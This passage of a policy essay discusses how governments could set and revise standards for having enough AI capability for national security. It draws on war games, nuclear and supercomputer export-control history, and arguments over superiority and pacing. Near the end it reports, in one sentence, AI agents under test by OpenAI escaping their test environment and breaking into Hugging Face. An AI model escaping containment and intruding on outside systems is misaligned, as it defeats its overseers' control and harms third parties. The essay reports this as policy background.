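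Referees can also refuse to accept a result. In a discussion under the Dupuy Institute's article, one participant describes the Japanese navy's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942. The American side sank several Japanese aircraft carriers, but the referees returned the ships to the game, and Japan won. In the real battle, Japan lost four carriers. A former brigade officer adds in the same discussion that staff never compared their war games' predictions with the results of later exercises.

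The Center for Strategic and International Studies published a more disciplined example in 2023, a series of war games on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The designers wrote the combat rules in advance and played the game 24 times, varying the assumptions. The invasion failed in most versions, with heavy losses on all sides, but succeeded when Taiwan fought alone. Readers can see which assumption changed the result even if they doubt the rules.

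Examiners of AI exercises could follow the same practice. They should fix the starting conditions and the rules for success beforehand, use different players in different runs, and record their predictions to check against live exercises. The exercises would still depend on intelligence about the rival, because somebody else has to play the rival's part. As with Nixon's criteria, they also cannot show whether an enemy would be deterred.

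### Which method to use

Officials should use exercises to decide whether a country meets a sufficiency standard, because the protective functions are about outcomes. Exercises are too expensive to run all the time, so officials can check minimums between them. If B had a certain number of chips, trained staff and tested backups when its services survived an attack in an exercise, officials can check each year that all three are still in place. If B misses a minimum, they should run a new exercise, since it may have found a substitute.

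Indices are suitable for scanning many countries and noticing broad changes. An analyst who sees a country rise quickly can look at the figures behind the score and decide what to investigate, but should not use the score to certify that anyone is safe. Adding measures together is sound when they share a unit and can replace each other, such as days of protection from respirators and days saved by a faster vaccine.

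### Countries that cannot be ranked

Some comparisons need no weights. Suppose State C scores 10 for compute, 90 for models, 55 for deployment and 35 for defence. It is below A and B on every measure, so it comes last under any set of positive weights.

A and B each lead on two measures, but analysts could still rank them if every reasonable set of weights gave the same order. If reviewers agree only that each weight should lie between 0.1 and 0.5, however, both sets used earlier are acceptable, and A comes first under one and B under the other. In that case A and B cannot be ranked overall, so an analyst should report that A has more computing power and B is better defended, and should resist requests for a single number.

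The United States and China are probably in this position. The United States leads by a wide margin in compute and by some months in models, while Kahl and Mitre think China is better placed to bring AI into its security organisations and leads in industrial robots. Sometimes the sources don't support a ranking even on one subject. For example, Prabhakar and colleagues decline to combine estimates of national AI talent because the sources define AI jobs differently.

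A government needs a ranking of states to know whether it has achieved superiority, but not to know whether it has sufficient capability. If State A repaired its cyber defences and passed the exercise it had failed, both states would have enough capability, and neither would need to know which was ahead.

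## Setting the threshold and revising it as AI changes

Exercises show whether a country passes a test, but someone must first set the passing standard, such as how long the water supply may be out or how large an outbreak may grow. American officials set similar thresholds for nuclear retaliation in the 1960s, when they had a unit to calculate with.

### Where the nuclear curve flattened

The officials called their aim *assured destruction*, the ability to absorb a surprise attack and then do unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith of the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office published their office's estimates in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), which the State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises. The estimates count delivered warheads in one-megaton equivalents.

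| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (37 million people) | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |

The first hundred warheads would destroy 59 percent of Soviet industry, while the second hundred would add only 13 percentage points. Returns would diminish even more sharply beyond 200.

The official goal was to be able to kill 20 to 25 percent of the population and destroy half of industry. A hundred warheads would more than meet the industrial goal, so the population goal set the requirement, which was a little under 200 warheads at the low end.

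Enthoven and Smith describe the goal as a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" that the president and Congress accepted. The secretary, McNamara, had started with 25 to 30 percent of the population and two thirds of industry, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011). The estimates don't show that losing 21 percent of the population would deter Moscow but losing 15 percent would not. By the same estimates, killing 30 percent would have taken far more than 200 warheads, so a stricter goal would have been expensive.

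The size of the missile force was also a political choice. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser at the time, wrote that McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find that number "acceptably large", and that he could not have shown it was strategically necessary. The air force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. A force of 1,000 early Minutemen could have lost four fifths of its missiles and still delivered 200 warheads of about a megaton each, not counting bombers or submarines. The estimates therefore support refusing 10,000 missiles better than they support buying 1,000.

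McNamara had briefly considered aiming instead for "damage limitation", which meant destroying the Soviet forces that could hurt the United States. Arms Control Wonk explains that this had no natural stopping point, because the Soviet Union could respond by building more targets. Assured destruction could have an upper limit because it threatened cities, and Moscow would not build more cities in response.

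Some curves are almost flat from the start. The Systems Analysis Office found that deaths in a nuclear war would be very high whether the United States defended zero, 25 or about 52 cities against missiles. A planner who sees this should look for another way to protect people before arguing about how much of the defence is enough.

### The equivalent curve for AI

For AI, the horizontal axis would show how much AI the defenders use for one protective function, and the vertical axis the test result. Each function needs its own curve, and each curve holds only for attackers of a given strength.

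Suppose, using invented figures, that each additional hundred copies of a model find half of the serious software flaws that remain undiscovered, and that engineers can fix at most 80 percent of all the flaws before an attack.

| Copies of the model | Flaws found | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 75% | 75% |
| 300 | 88% | 80% |
| 400 | 94% | 80% |

Running more than 300 copies of the AI adds nothing. If attackers become faster and leave the engineers time to fix only 40 percent, even 100 copies are more than the engineers can keep up with, so the country is less safe but adding copies would not help.

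The returns to additional AI should level off most clearly for the function of guarding against cut-offs. Once a country can run all its essential tasks on AI it controls, an extra copy adds nothing to that function. For biological defence, AI might shorten the search for a vaccine, but factories, clinical trials and stocks of respirators would soon limit the benefit.

Nuclear deterrence may weaken suddenly rather than gradually, because submarines might stay hidden through many improvements in a rival's sensors and then become detectable after one more.

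The need for AI is least likely to level off in conventional defence, because each side's drones and command posts are the other side's targets, as missiles were in damage limitation. Restricting defence to the country's own territory limits that need only loosely. Examiners can check all these expectations by repeating an exercise with different amounts of AI.

### Three ways to write the figure

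A drafter can set a threshold as a fixed level of performance, a ratio to a rival or a lead in months.

| Form | Example | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | Water returns within 24 hours of a simulated attack | A repeatable test with realistic attackers | The simulated attackers fall behind real ones |
| Ratio | At least half the rival's compute | Reliable counts for both sides | The requirement rises with the rival's total, whether or not the danger does |
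| Lead in months | A year ahead of the rival's best model | Dated test scores and knowledge of unreleased models | Defenders may not use the time |

A fixed level should describe the protection rather than the model, because a model that scores 150 on a capability index may be impressive when the level is set and ordinary a year later. A requirement such as "water returns within 24 hours" can stay the same for decades while examiners update the attackers they test it against.

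It is difficult to tell whether a country has met a standard set as a ratio. The American advantage in compute among leading developers is estimated at between 6 to 1 and 18 to 1, so if a standard required 8 to 1, nobody could say with confidence whether the United States met it. Two rivals also cannot both meet a standard that requires a ratio above 1 to 1.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, expresses its goal in months. It argues that the United States and its allies may be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China in frontier models by 2028, and puts the lead at the time at "at least several months". Its security argument is that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model like Mythos Preview first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure, and that a government can deploy some new capabilities within weeks. Anthropic also argues that a close race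 would push companies to release models without enough safety testing, and that a lead would give democracies time to set the rules for AI.

These reasons support wanting a lead, but they don't explain why it should be 12 to 24 months. The paper names no harm that a 12-month lead would prevent and a six-month lead would not. The range appears to be based on what tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation could achieve, much as McNamara's 1,000 missiles were based on what Congress would accept. Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. The paper says the competition has no finish line, and in its favourable scenario the lead is still growing in 2028, so it gives a country that reached 24 months no reason to stop.

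The drafter could limit the lead required by basing it on the time defenders need. Suppose they need nine months to protect essential services against a new model's attacks. A nine-month lead would then be enough, provided the defenders get the model at the start. If they cut their response time to three months, a three-month lead would be enough. But if software maintainers keep patching as slowly as they have patched the flaws Anthropic reported, even a long lead might not be enough.

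### Breakout time

Arms control has used a figure in months that was tied to a response. A country's *breakout time* is how long it would need, after deciding to build a bomb, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one:

breakout time = enrichment work still to do ÷ enrichment work done per month

Suppose a bomb needs 5,000 units of enrichment work and a country's centrifuges do 400 a month. The country's breakout time is 12.5 months. If it already has partly enriched uranium that accounts for 3,000 of those units, its breakout time is five months. Breakout time therefore combines in one figure the number of centrifuges, their quality, the stock of uranium and how far the country has enriched it.

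The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited all of these to lengthen the breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. American officials argued that a year was long enough to detect an attempt and respond. The estimate excluded the time needed to turn uranium into a usable weapon, could not account for secret facilities, and held only while the limits stayed in force. In July 2024, six years after the United States left the agreement, Secretary of State Antony Blinken put the breakout time at one or two weeks.

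An AI version would estimate how long a rival needs to put a named capability into use. To take invented figures, the rival might need two months to assemble the chips, six to train the model and three to deploy it, for a total of 11. Physics fixes the enrichment work that a bomb requires, but better algorithms reduce the compute that a given AI capability requires. If that requirement falls threefold in a year, the same chips can finish the training in two months instead of six, and the total drops to seven. A drafter who uses such a figure has to recalculate it often, and should treat it as an upper estimate because the rival may know methods that the analysts do not.

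### Supercomputer thresholds from 1992 to 2006

American export controls on supercomputers show what happens when officials revise a computing threshold over many years. Exporters needed a licence to sell a machine above a set speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table combines the thresholds with the speeds that supported certain military uses, both taken from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). From 1996, the thresholds are those for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

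| Announced or in force | Threshold (MTOPS) | Listed military uses that newly fell below it |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | None |
| 1994 | 1,500 | None |
| 1996 | 7,000 | Strike aircraft design (4,000–6,000) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Shallow-water modelling for submarine design (8,000–9,000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Modelling turbulence around aircraft (15,500–17,500) |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Nuclear blast simulation (10,457–21,125); automatic target recognition (24,000+) |
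| January 2001 | 85,000 | Three-dimensional modelling for nuclear weapons (46,000–76,000) |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Processing signals from towed sonar (120,000+) |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Even so, keeping it in step with ordinary products was difficult. A typical new desktop computer in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 threshold.

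In 1995 the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study that tried to derive the figure from military needs. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, asked engineers for the smallest machine on which they could usefully do each job. The answer often depended on how soon they needed the result. A computer that takes a week to break a code may be useless if the message matters only today. Once engineers had solved a problem of a given size, the smallest machine they needed for it tended to shrink because the software improved.

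The study found that one group of uses, in weapons research, began at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, in military operations such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, began at 10,000. A threshold above 7,000 would therefore release computers fast enough for some of the weapons research, while one below 4,000 to 5,000 would be pointless because computers of that speed were already too common to control. In mid-1995 a sensible threshold lay between those bounds. But Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, which would leave no workable threshold that could restrict all the computers needed for the first group. They expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade, above the 10,000 at which the second group began. They recommended a review at least every 12 months, and observed that officials tended to put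 reviews off until industry complained loudly enough.

Auditors criticised how the government used this work. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study had no empirical evidence for its claim that certain computers were uncontrollable, and that it had examined only American military uses. The study's principal author replied that the government did not collect the data needed to assess other countries. Officials could not explain why they had set a separate threshold of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, well below the speed described in the study as uncontrollable. The Energy Department finished its own assessment of the nuclear risk two and a half years after the change. It concluded that faster computers could help China's weapons programme considerably, but that a country building its first simple bomb could manage with personal computers.

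In 1998 the Commerce Department's export-control agency, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced that the 1995 forecast was correct and that machines above 2,000 MTOPS were widely available. GAO found in the same year that countries such as China could not readily buy them from foreign suppliers without restrictions. The machines were common, but most came from American firms or from countries with similar controls. "Widely available" is therefore a poor trigger for a revision unless the drafter specifies who can buy the technology and from which suppliers.

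Goodman and Wolcott, now with Patrick Homer, were more pessimistic in their follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. They concluded that export controls were still viable but much weaker, and that it had become hard to find a use that was vital to security, that a country of concern would pursue, and that controls could seriously delay.

To improve the revisions, Congress required the president to report, for each change, on whether such computers were available from foreign suppliers, all their potential military uses, and how those uses would affect American security. GAO judged two of these reports inadequate in *Export Controls* (2000). People were already linking ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, while the new threshold for a single machine was 28,000. Government and industry experts told the auditors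 that MTOPS was an outdated measure. Looking back from today's controls on AI chips, Lewis makes the same criticism in *H200*, that buyers could get round the limit by combining weaker chips.

The government replaced the measure in 2006, but GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the accompanying report still did not fully meet any of the three requirements. Officials had licensed 29 powerful computers for export with extensive conditions since 2002, and 28 of them would have needed no licence under the new threshold. The Defense Department responded that it was impractical to analyse every potential military use. This is a fair objection to the law, and a reason to limit an AI standard to a short list of functions.

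Through all these revisions, officials mostly followed the market. This makes some sense for an export rule, because a licence requirement achieves little when a buyer can get the same machine elsewhere. But a sufficiency standard has to respond in the opposite way. If a dangerous capability becomes widely available, more attackers have it, so the tests for defenders should become harder.

### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

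The best-known threshold for AI models has the same weakness. President Biden's order of October 2023 required companies to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. A training run of that size would take about 29,000 H100 chips 100 days at 40 percent of their peak speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a California law signed that September uses the same figure.

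A compute threshold can be applied before training starts, because a company already knows roughly how much compute it will use, whereas capabilities can be tested only once the model exists. But the threshold goes out of date in two ways. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If growth continues at that rate and the largest model sits exactly at the threshold today, the largest in two years will use 25 times as much, and many unremarkable models will have crossed the threshold. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, a developer in two years will need only a ninth of the original compute, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, to match today's model, so an equally capable model will fall below the threshold.

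Raising the threshold would exempt the unremarkable models but miss more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse. Gupta and Reddie would base the thresholds on test results instead. If evaluators found that a cluster of mid-range chips was enough to automate the search for software flaws, the Commerce Department would have to update its limits immediately. Testing before setting limits is better, although evaluators can discover only the dangers they test for.

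### How quickly a capability becomes cheap

Revision is also urgent because a criminal group may soon be able to afford a capability that only a large state can afford this year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of about five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another. The table applies four of these rates to a capability that costs $100 million a year to run.

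| Fall in cost per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Time until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold | $31 million | $9.6 million | 47 months |
| 5-fold | $20 million | $4 million | 34 months |
| **13-fold** | **$7.7 million** | **$0.6 million** | **22 months** |
| 24.5-fold | $4.1 million | $0.2 million | 17 months |

A planner who assumes the wrong rate could expect a small group to need almost four years to afford the capability when it will need less than a year and a half. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* confirms that prices have fallen at very different rates for different tasks. These rates come from benchmarks, and an attack may have costs that AI does not reduce, such as laboratory equipment. Examiners should therefore measure the cost of the attacks on their own list instead of relying on a general rate.

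AI also gets cheaper for defenders. If a country needs a fixed amount of work from a given model to sort its network logs, that work should cost less every year. A ministry that asks for the same budget again should explain what has made the task harder.

The rate of decline also suggests how often to repeat the estimate:

months between estimates = 12 × ln(largest acceptable error) ÷ ln(yearly fall in cost)

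Here ln is the natural logarithm, and both quantities are multiples. If planners can tolerate an estimate of up to twice the current cost, they need a new one about every three months when costs fall 13-fold a year, and about every five months when costs fall fivefold. If they review the estimate only once a year and costs fall 13-fold, it would be 13 times too high by the next review.

### A draft review rule

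A standard should contain the rule for its own revision, so that officials cannot postpone it until somebody complains. A first draft might read:

1. Every three months, examiners estimate the cost of each attack on the test list, using the cheapest AI that can carry it out.
2. Every six months, they repeat the simulated cyberattacks with the best AI that attackers could have.
3. Every year, they repeat the exercises for the other functions, including the switch-off drill.
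4. They begin an early review within 30 days if a model completes a listed attack for the first time, a real attack stops an essential service for longer than the standard allows, a foreign supplier withdraws AI that such a service uses, or the cost of an attack falls below the sum that the standard assumes an attacker can spend.
5. They give a range for every estimate, list the sources they rejected, and record a pass only if the country passes at the unfavourable end of the range.
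6. Anyone who proposes to raise or lower a required level must name the protective function concerned and supply the evidence.
7. A pass expires after 15 months without a new exercise.

The intervals are judgements, as McNamara's percentages were. The quarterly estimate follows from the calculation above, while the yearly exercises are a compromise between keeping up with AI and limiting disruption to hospitals and army units. Because attackers will improve before the next exercise, examiners should make each one harder than today's threat requires. Since next year's models aren't available yet, examiners can instead give the mock attackers stolen passwords or a foothold inside the network.

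The early-review clause covers only the listed attacks, because reviews could be constant if every new benchmark record triggered one. Mythos Preview would probably have triggered an early review in April 2026, as would the two models that solved the hardest hacking test of Britain's AI Security Institute by December.

The clause on ranges also affects when a review begins. Suppose the standard assumes that a criminal group can spend $1 million, and examiners estimate that an attack costs between $400,000 and $3 million. The review should start now because the unfavourable end of that range, $400,000, is already within the group's budget, even though the middle is above it.

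The requirement for evidence is there because GAO found in 2006 that officials could not document how they reached their new threshold. The requirement also allows the threshold to be lowered. If water companies install manual controls and prove in a drill that the controls work, the country may need fewer copies of a model during a cut-off, and the required number should fall.

When a pass expires, the government has to report that it does not know whether the country has enough AI capability. An expired pass is not a failure, and it does not justify buying more AI until the examiners have run the exercise.

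## Testing whether the standard stays limited to security

"Enough AI to defend the country" could mean tested backups at every hospital or a permanent lead over China. A drafter can use three tests to check whether a standard is limited to security.

1. The *stopping-point test*: some result would lead the government to say that security requires no more.
2. The *adoption test*: a rival could adopt the same standard, and both countries could meet it at once.
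3. The *weakening test*: the country can meet the standard without taking away what others need to protect themselves.

| Standard | Stopping point | Adoption | Weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water returns within 24 hours of a simulated attack | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Spend a tenth more on AI for defence every year | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Stay 12 months ahead of the rival's best model | Pass | Fail | Pass |
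| Be able to find all the rival's submarines | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Dominate AI | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Three of these standards fail only one test each, so a drafter needs all three tests. For example, two countries could each learn to find the other's submarines, but then neither would have a safe deterrent. The 12-month lead passes the weakening test because a country could achieve it through its own research. But slowing the rival down would work just as well, and officials may find it easier.

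Nuclear retaliation is a borderline case because it deters only while the rival's cities remain exposed to attack. It passes the weakening test if the country relies on making its own weapons harder to destroy, but it would fail if the standard required the country to destroy the rival's missile defences.

A standard that fails a test may still be necessary, because a lead may be the only thing that can protect a country. But a lead leaves another country less safe, so a government that seeks one should expect that country to respond.

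### When two countries want the same ratio

For standards written as ratios, a little algebra settles the adoption test. Suppose country A has capability *a*, country B has capability *b*, and each wants at least *k* times as much as the other:

*a* ≥ *k* × *b* and *b* ≥ *k* × *a*

If *r* is the ratio of A's capability to B's, A is satisfied when *r* is at least *k*, and B is satisfied when *r* is at most 1 ÷ *k*. Both are satisfied when:

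*k* ≤ *r* ≤ 1 ÷ *k*

| *k* | Ratios that satisfy both countries |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.12 to 8.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 2.5 |
| 1 | Exactly 1 |
| 1.2 | None |

When *k* is 1.2, A needs a ratio of at least 1.2 and B needs one of at most 0.83, and no ratio satisfies both. Both countries can succeed only if *k* is 1 or less, so a standard that requires even a 1 percent lead fails.

The United States has about eight times as much AI compute as China, counting by who uses the chips. At that ratio, both countries meet the standard only if *k* is about 0.12 or less. Both could adopt "at least half the rival's compute" in principle, but China would have to quadruple its compute to meet it today. A low *k* doesn't ensure that either country is safe, so the exercises need to test whether a country can protect itself with an eighth of its rival's compute.

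Ratios get harder to satisfy as more countries adopt them. If three countries each want *k* times the capability of the other two combined, adding up their requirements shows that *k* can be at most 0.5. The United States, Russia and China therefore cannot each match the other two together, whether they count warheads or chips.

### Defence that cannot attack

A country's total capability is a crude measure of its safety, because country A's safety depends on its own ability to defend and its rival B's ability to attack. Suppose a country is safe when its defence is at least *k* times its rival's offence, where *k* is now the amount of defence needed to stop one unit of offence.

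If countries can buy defence separately from offence, both can be safe at any *k*, though a higher *k* means each needs more defence. If each has 100 units of offence and *k* is 3, for example, each needs 300 units of defence, which it can buy without making the other less safe. But if offence and defence come from the same stock, every unit that protects one country also threatens the other, so, as before, both can be safe only if *k* is 1 or less.

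Real countries usually have some of each. Suppose *k* is 1.5, and A and B each have 100 units of general-purpose AI, which can attack or defend, and 50 units of pure defence. Each needs 150 units and has exactly 150. A then adds 40 units of general-purpose AI to be on the safe side. B now needs 210 and is 60 short. If B buys 60 units of pure defence, A loses nothing and the matter ends there. If B buys general-purpose AI instead, it starts a race:

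| Purchase of general-purpose AI | Result |
|---|---|
| A adds 40 | B is 60 short |
| B adds 60 | A is 50 short |
| A adds 50 | B is 75 short |
| B adds 75 | A is 112.5 short |

Both countries wanted only to be safe. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*: what one state does to protect itself makes another less secure. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) identifies two conditions that weaken it, which are that defence has the advantage over offence and that defensive forces differ from offensive ones. Each condition may or may not hold, which gives four situations that the model can express in terms of *k*.

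| | Offence and defence come from the same stock | Countries can buy defence separately |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence has the advantage (*k* below 1)** | Both can be safe if neither gets too far ahead | Both can be safe cheaply |
| **Offence has the advantage (*k* above 1)** | At least one is unsafe | Both can be safe at a high price |

Charles Glaser, a political scientist at George Washington University, has applied the idea to the United States and China. He told the university's magazine, GW Research (2011), that the two could end up at war even if both wanted only enough security to defend themselves. But an ocean between two countries makes each harder to attack, as do nuclear weapons that can be used to retaliate, so each of these factors lowers *k* in the model.

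*Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state by building up military strength, but this may frighten an insecure state into a build-up of its own. The adoption test assumes an insecure rival, since a greedy one would want more even after it was safe. Because a government seldom knows for certain which kind it faces, it has good reason to prefer pure defence, which protects against a greedy state without alarming an insecure one.

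### How separable AI defence is

Respirators, manual controls for water pumps, tested backups and quieter submarines cannot attack anyone. An AI that finds software flaws can.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that offence has the advantage in both biology and attacks on infrastructure. Developing a cure takes longer than releasing a pathogen. Unlike programs such as the Chrome browser, which get frequent updates, power and water systems can go unpatched for years or even decades, because they must run without interruption or because the software's maker has gone out of business. If the paper is right about infrastructure, *k* is above 1 there, and a country gains most from protection that doesn't depend on software, such as manual controls.

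Developers can also give defence a head start over attack by releasing a new model to vetted defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. The model can still be used for attacks, but most attackers don't have it for a few months. The head start helps only organisations that fix flaws before it ends. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, which is long enough for an organisation that patches in 87 days, but not for a power company that goes years without updating its software.

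Whether such a scheme also makes a rival safer depends on who benefits. A patch for a widely used browser protects a hospital in Shanghai as well as one in Chicago, although it also shows attackers where the flaw was. Access to the model itself is shared less evenly. American infrastructure operators were among the first to regain access to Mythos 5 in June 2026. Beijing also has to assume that American intelligence agencies can use any model that American defenders can, so Chinese officials may see early access for defenders as early access for attackers. They could run a similar scheme with Chinese models, so early access can pass the adoption test. But two such schemes would reassure each side only if both published their fixes for shared software.

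Expressing the standard as a compute ratio does not limit it to security. Parrack argues that with nine times China's compute, the United States could put several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker. That may well protect Americans, but the defenders would be copies of general-purpose models on general-purpose chips, and their owners could order them to attack instead. A Chinese planner would see up to nine potential attackers for every Chinese defender.

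### The case that only superiority is safe

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for superiority in a 2024 essay series. His argument concerns *superintelligence*, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work.

Aschenbrenner argues that once AI can do the work of scientists and engineers, a country could run billions of copies and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A country that got there slightly earlier would then have far better weapons. He compares this with the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition had equipment 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

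The conversion from months to decades is a multiplication:

technological lead = lead in time × speed-up in research

If research goes ten times faster, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, the same gap as in the Gulf War. A six-month lead equals five years. If research only doubles in speed, a six-month lead equals one year.

In Aschenbrenner's view, even nuclear weapons would not protect the country that came second. New sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. A treaty would be unstable because either side could break out of it and gain a decisive advantage before the other could respond. A comfortable lead would also make AI safer, because a country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that it still controlled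 its systems. It probably wouldn't dare to do so with a lead of only two months.

A sufficiency standard relies on exercises in which examiners can test a power grid against the best existing AI, but not against a weapon that a superintelligence will invent next year. A country might therefore pass every test and be defenceless within a year. Making the exercises harder than today's threat helps against gradual progress, but not against a kind of weapon nobody has imagined.

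The premise about research has also become more plausible since 2024. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei says AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of models. Amodei runs Anthropic and can see this happening inside the company.

### Would a rival let anyone win?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept much of this argument but reject the conclusion. They agree that superintelligence could give one state a monopoly on power, which is why they expect other states to stop it. They call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*. No state can safely bid for dominance, because it can expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

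Their paper sets out the possible attacks in order of severity. Spies would first collect information from developers' phones and office messages. Saboteurs could then covertly corrupt a training run. If that failed, a state could openly attack data centres and power plants, first with software and then with missiles, before threatening targets unrelated to AI. Moving the computers underground would take three to five times as long to build and could bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still sabotage the project during construction.

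If this account is right, a country that seeks superiority makes itself a target and may never get the protection it wants. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a race could lead officials to accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of their own AI, an outcome in which nobody would win.

The standard "be able to disable a rival's bid for dominance" has a stopping point, and both countries could meet it. It does less well on the weakening test, because it works only while each side's data centres stay exposed. The paper calls for formal understandings against fortifying them, which it compares to the 1972 treaty that restricted missile defences. But a country might also want to fortify its data centres because its hospitals depend on them, and a rival could not easily tell whether the aim was to protect hospitals or a bid for dominance.

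That difficulty is part of a larger one, which AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes. States have to see a bid for dominance in time to stop it. Watching chips and data centres misses new algorithms, and DeepSeek's R1 surprised American policymakers in January 2025. A breakthrough might come faster than analysts can recognise it. Research happens at many laboratories, often at several sites. Spying is itself provocative, partly because a spy who learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to copy the rival's work.

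A state can therefore miss a real bid for dominance, or mistake a national cloud service for one and attack it. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose one large AI project in 50 is a real bid, and analysts recognise 90 percent of real bids but wrongly suspect 5 percent of ordinary projects. For every 1,000 projects, they will identify 18 of the 20 real bids and wrongly suspect 49 of the other 980, so nearly three quarters of their alarms will be false. These figures are invented, but as long as real bids are rare, even a state with good intelligence will often suspect the wrong projects.

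Fear makes this worse, because if each side believes the other will attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first. Mutual sabotage may discourage an open, years-long programme to seize control of the world, but it does not reliably prevent a secret one, and it may cause a conflict over a project that threatened nobody.

### Would a lead bring control?

In another reply, *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) doubts that being ahead in AI would let a country control others. Bauschard agrees that democracies need enough capability to deter aggression, but asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also decide wars. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant.

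The Gulf War comparison is open to the same doubt. The coalition led in equipment that trained soldiers already had, not in designs. Outside cyber operations, armed forces would still be slow to deploy new inventions unless AI also sped up factories and training. Aschenbrenner expects robots to speed up the factories.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to find nearly all of its weapons. If a country has eight missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of finding each one, there is a 34 percent chance that at least one escapes. A single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy several cities. But the chances may not be independent, because one breakthrough in sensing might expose all eight submarines at once.

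The argument for superiority therefore depends on how much AI speeds up research, how quickly armed forces can use the results, and whether nuclear weapons survive. A government can look for evidence on each, for instance by repeatedly searching for its own submarines to see whether they are getting easier to find. If AI makes them easy to find and no countermeasure works, the advocates of superiority will have been right about the danger that matters most. Until then, their argument justifies close monitoring and generous safety margins, but it doesn't show that a country passing the five protective tests is unsafe.

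### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter about *pacing*, or deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible. In September, Amodei proposed a pacing plan, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call to slow down. Leavy (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

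Much of the dispute has been about how much of its lead the United States can spare. Parrack, writing in October for the research group Forethought, thinks it can spare a good deal, because its main advantage is in compute and pacing doesn't use that up. By Parrack's figures, a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. If research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, as these figures imply, the American company could match its counterpart's speed with 29 percent of its compute, or exceed it by 40 percent with 57 percent. It could use the rest for safety, security or customers.

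Parrack also suggests that pacing may lose no time if it prevents accidents, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. A lead that China can steal overnight is not worth much, so time spent securing models may preserve more of the lead than it uses.

Slowing US AI development would also slow China's to some extent. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal. If Chinese companies lost four weeks whenever American ones lost six, the American lead would shrink by only two weeks.

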